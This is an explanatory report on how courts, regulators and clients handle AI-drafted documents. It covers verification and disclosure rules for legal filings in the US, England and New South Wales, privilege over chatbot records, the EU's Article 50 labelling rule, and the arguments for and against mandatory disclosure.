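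Other courts focus on whether filers have checked AI output. Florida's Supreme Court adopted a rule that treats a lawyer's signature as a representation that the lawyer verified the legal authorities, including any that AI produced (State Bar of Wisconsin's *Florida Adopts AI Pleading Rule*; Rabb's June 2026 *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings*). Connecticut's state judges require lawyers and self-represented litigants to independently verify AI-produced citations, authorities and evidence, and can end the case of anyone who does not (Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*).

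In November 2026, the federal appeals court for the 10th Circuit introduced mandatory human review of all filings that use AI, a requirement Henderson (2026) calls unprecedented in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*. In October, New York's state courts issued a guide under which lawyers need not disclose AI use but must verify every citation and document the check, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026).

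A lawyer who discloses AI use on the first page alerts the judge to look more closely, but does not vouch for having checked the filing. Florida's rule makes the lawyer vouch for that check, and it also covers bad citations copied from an old brief without AI. Nobody seems to have measured whether either kind of rule reduces false citations.

Individual judges also issue standing orders, so a lawyer with two cases in the same courthouse may have to follow different rules. The only safe course is to check the assigned judge's current requirements for each case.

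### England and New South Wales

English lawyers have no general duty to tell a court that they used AI. Under the judiciary's October 2025 guidance, a lawyer who uses AI responsibly has no reason to mention it, though this depends on the context. Judges can ask lawyers to confirm that they checked their citations.

This approach relies on lawyers' professional responsibility, as does the High Court's 2025 ruling in *Ayinde*. Dame Victoria Sharp held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. She also told managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take practical steps to make sure this happens. Judges can respond to false material with public criticism, costs orders, referral to a regulator, contempt proceedings or referral to the police.

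In February 2026, a working group of the Civil Justice Council consulted on whether the civil courts needed new rules. It saw no need for lawyers to declare AI use in briefs or statements of case, the documents that set out each side's claims, as long as a named lawyer took responsibility for them. It worried that a declaration would cause more questions and delays, and that AI was becoming so common in legal software that lawyers might struggle to say when they had used it. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, responded that their professional standards were robust enough for AI use (Inner Temple Library (2026)).

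The working group treated witness statements differently because they are supposed to be in the witness's own words. A lawyer who asks a model to polish "the delivery was late and I was annoyed" might get "the delay caused me considerable distress", which is better English but changes the evidence.

In its final report in October 2026, the working group recommended that witnesses of fact declare that AI has not "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statements (Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026)). Experts can use AI, but would have to explain any effect on the substance of their reports in enough detail for opponents to test the evidence. The working group rejected a general duty on lawyers to name their AI tools (Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use in court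 documents*) and a requirement for parties to ask permission to use AI (Carolino (2026), in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*).

These are recommendations to the committee that writes the civil court rules and are not in force. Some judges are not waiting for new rules. In November, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reported an instruction in line with the recommendation on experts.

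Lawyers have already objected to the word "influenced", which might cover routine preparation and research (Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*). Suppose a witness asks a chatbot to summarize 300 old emails, remembers a forgotten meeting as a result, and then describes it without any help. The words are the witness's own, but AI helped determine what the statement covers. The committee will need to include examples like this if it wants witnesses to sign the declaration honestly.

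New South Wales is stricter. Under a Supreme Court practice note on generative AI, in effect since February 2025, affidavits and witness statements must state that AI did not generate their content. If a lawyer uses AI to prepare written submissions, the submissions must confirm that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant.

| Court | Requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Texas, federal | Disclose AI on a brief's first page | Rule dated September 2024 |
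| One magistrate judge in Pennsylvania | Disclose the tool and the AI portions, and certify citations | Order dated May 2025 |
| Florida state courts | Signature confirms that authorities were verified | Adopted by June 2026 |
| 10th Circuit, federal appeals | Human review of filings that use AI | Introduced November 2026 |
| New York state courts | Verify citations and document the check, no disclosure | Guide issued October 2026 |
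| New South Wales Supreme Court | No AI-generated content in witness statements, and confirmed citations in AI-assisted submissions | Took effect February 2025 |
| English and Welsh civil courts | Lawyers responsible for accuracy, no general disclosure | Current position |
| English and Welsh civil courts | Declarations by witnesses and experts | Recommended October 2026, not in force |

### Chatbot conversations and legal privilege

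People who draft with a chatbot leave a record of what they asked, and an opponent may be able to obtain it. In November 2025, FBI agents seized devices containing 31 documents that a criminal defendant, Bradley Heppner, had generated with Claude to prepare for meetings with his lawyers (Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026)). He had entered information from his lawyers and produced reports on defense strategy, which he later gave them. His lawyers had not suggested that he do this, according to the law firm Cohen & Gresser.

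In February 2026, a federal judge in New York held that prosecutors could see reports that a defendant, Heppner, had prepared using the AI chatbot Claude (*United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff, 2026). Heppner had claimed attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. It did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner was using a public service whose terms did not guarantee confidentiality. He had also claimed protection under the work product doctrine, which covers material prepared for litigation. That claim failed because he had prepared the reports on his own initiative and not at his lawyers' direction. Sending the reports to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

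The ruling is narrow because it comes from one trial judge, whose decisions do not bind other courts, and concerns a client acting alone. A lawyer's own use of AI to prepare a case raises different issues, and a client who uses a chatbot at a lawyer's direction may have a stronger claim to privilege. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* lists that possibility and cites *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a ruling that protected AI-assisted work product.

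It is less clear whether a company's paid AI service would make a difference. AI Law Wiki suggests that confidentiality assurances might lead to a different result, while Bloomberg Government says the reasoning extends to some business services that let nonlawyers ask legal questions. A confidentiality agreement would help with secrecy, but the user would still not be communicating with a lawyer. A manager who wants to turn a lawyer's memo into a staff email should therefore ask the lawyer before pasting the memo into a chatbot.

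The only prosecution witness in an English rape trial had used AI to prepare, and their phone contained practice cross-examination questions with suggested answers. The trial judge halted the case for witness coaching, but the Court of Appeal ordered it relisted because a jury could see the AI documents and take them into account. The appeal judges still thought courts should firmly discourage witnesses from preparing this way (Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026)).

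### Consultants' contracts and policies

Consultants have no equivalent of the lawyers' conduct rules, so a client who wants to know about AI drafting should require disclosure in the contract. A consultancy's internal policy protects the client much less, because the consultancy can change it, staff can ignore it, and the client usually cannot enforce it unless the contract refers to it. A policy also may not prevent errors, since the Delaware law firm that apologized for false quotations had both a policy and training.

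Vague contract terms do not help much either, as freelancers' misreadings of their clients' AI policies show. A useful clause would cover which parts AI may draft, which client data the consultant may enter, who checks the sources and who pays to correct mistakes. For example:

*The consultant will tell the client before delivery which sections AI drafted. A named member of the team will open every cited source and confirm that it supports the report.*

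If the Australian government's contract with Deloitte had included such a clause and Deloitte had followed it, someone would have looked for the nonexistent book before the report was published. The clause also gives the client a specific obligation to enforce if the contractor doesn't check.

### The EU's labeling rule

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It requires organizations to label AI-generated or AI-manipulated text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They do not have to label the text if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for it (Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*).

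The European Commission (2026) published guidelines on these terms in July. They define public interest broadly, including politics, justice, public health, consumer safety and finance, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The review must be substantive, so a quick skim is not enough. Any material change by AI after a person signs off cancels the exemption. Text written before August 2 needs a label if the organization publishes it on or after that date and no exemption applies (Peterka Partners).

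| Document | Label needed? |
|---|---|
| A consultant's confidential report to one company | No, because nobody publishes it |
| An unreviewed AI article on drug safety on a company's website | Yes |
| The same article after an editor properly reviews it and the company takes editorial responsibility | No |
| The reviewed article after AI rewrites its conclusions | Yes, unless someone reviews it again |

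A company is responsible for labeling even if a freelancer operates the AI on its behalf and under its control (European Commission). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Mishcon de Reya). The guidelines are not legally binding (Addleshaw Goddard), so courts may read the exemption differently.

Most writing delegated to AI falls outside the labeling rule because emails, memos and client reports are not published. A different part of Article 50 covers AI agents that deal with people directly, and it requires developers to design them to disclose that they are artificial and whom they act for. A manager who asks a model to draft an email to a supplier and then sends it does not have to mention AI, but an agent that negotiates with the supplier on its own must identify itself.

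### Should disclosure be mandatory?

Supporters of mandatory disclosure can argue that clients need it to make informed choices. The client in the lease example might ask for a senior lawyer to reread the letter, or object to the associate putting the lease into an outside company's system, but can do neither without knowing that a model was involved.

Disclosure would also help clients judge the price. A client quoted $2,000 for a letter might accept that price if the letter takes a lawyer five hours, but negotiate if AI has cut the work to two. This argument is weaker for hourly bills, because lawyers must already charge only for the time they work. Even then, a client who knows the lawyer used AI is better able to question a bill for five hours.

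The argument from personal judgment seems stronger. When a consultant writes "in our view, you should close the factory", the client is paying for someone's judgment. If the consultant took that view from a model and merely found it plausible, the client has been misled about what they bought, even if the advice turns out to be good.

Opponents of disclosure rules reply that a signature already makes someone responsible for the text. This works well for court filings, where lawyers can lose their licenses and the other side has a reason to check the citations. It works less well for self-represented litigants, who have no license to lose, and the English working group urgently wants guidance for them. In consulting, clients can learn from a signature whom to blame if the advice fails, but not how much thought went into it.

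Another objection is that a label reveals little. "Prepared with AI" could mean that a model corrected the spelling or wrote every word. Labels also become less informative as AI use spreads. Suppose 2% of AI-assisted briefs contain a false citation, compared with 0.5% of other briefs:

if 10% of briefs use AI: overall risk = (10% × 2%) + (90% × 0.5%) = 0.65%

if 80% of briefs use AI: overall risk = (80% × 2%) + (20% × 0.5%) = 1.7%

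In the first case, the judge learns from a label that a brief is about three times as risky as average. In the second, a labeled brief's 2% risk is barely above average, and the judge has to check almost everything anyway.

Mandatory labels can also penalize honest writers. Disclosing AI use tends to reduce readers' trust in the writer, and detectors are too unreliable to catch everyone who stays silent. A careful lawyer who discloses may lose a client's trust while a careless one who says nothing keeps it. The penalty might shrink if everyone complied and labels became ordinary, but such wide compliance is unlikely when the rule is hard to enforce.

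### Rules for particular documents and checks

AI use should probably be disclosed in some documents but not all, depending on whether readers rely on who wrote the words or only on their accuracy. A witness statement loses much of its value if the words are not the witness's, so a declaration about AI is worthwhile. A judge reading a brief needs the cases to be real and relevant, and who wrote the argument matters little. Client advice is somewhere in between, because the client needs correct law but is also paying for a lawyer's judgment.

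For briefs and reports, a statement of what the writer checked would be more useful than a label disclosing AI use. It could read, "I have read every decision cited here and confirmed that it supports the point I cite it for." If all lawyers had to include it, it would not single out those who use AI. It would also cover human errors, such as the false or misstated sources that law students produced without AI in the 2024 trial.

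When giving advice, the writer could add that the recommendation is their own and that they can explain it. This is similar to the teachers' idea that disclosure should describe the review, and it addresses the question about personal judgment more directly than a label does.

People can sign such statements without doing the work, just as they can sign a brief without reading it. But a specific false statement is easier to prove and punish than general carelessness. Having to sign such a statement may also make an honest lawyer pause first.
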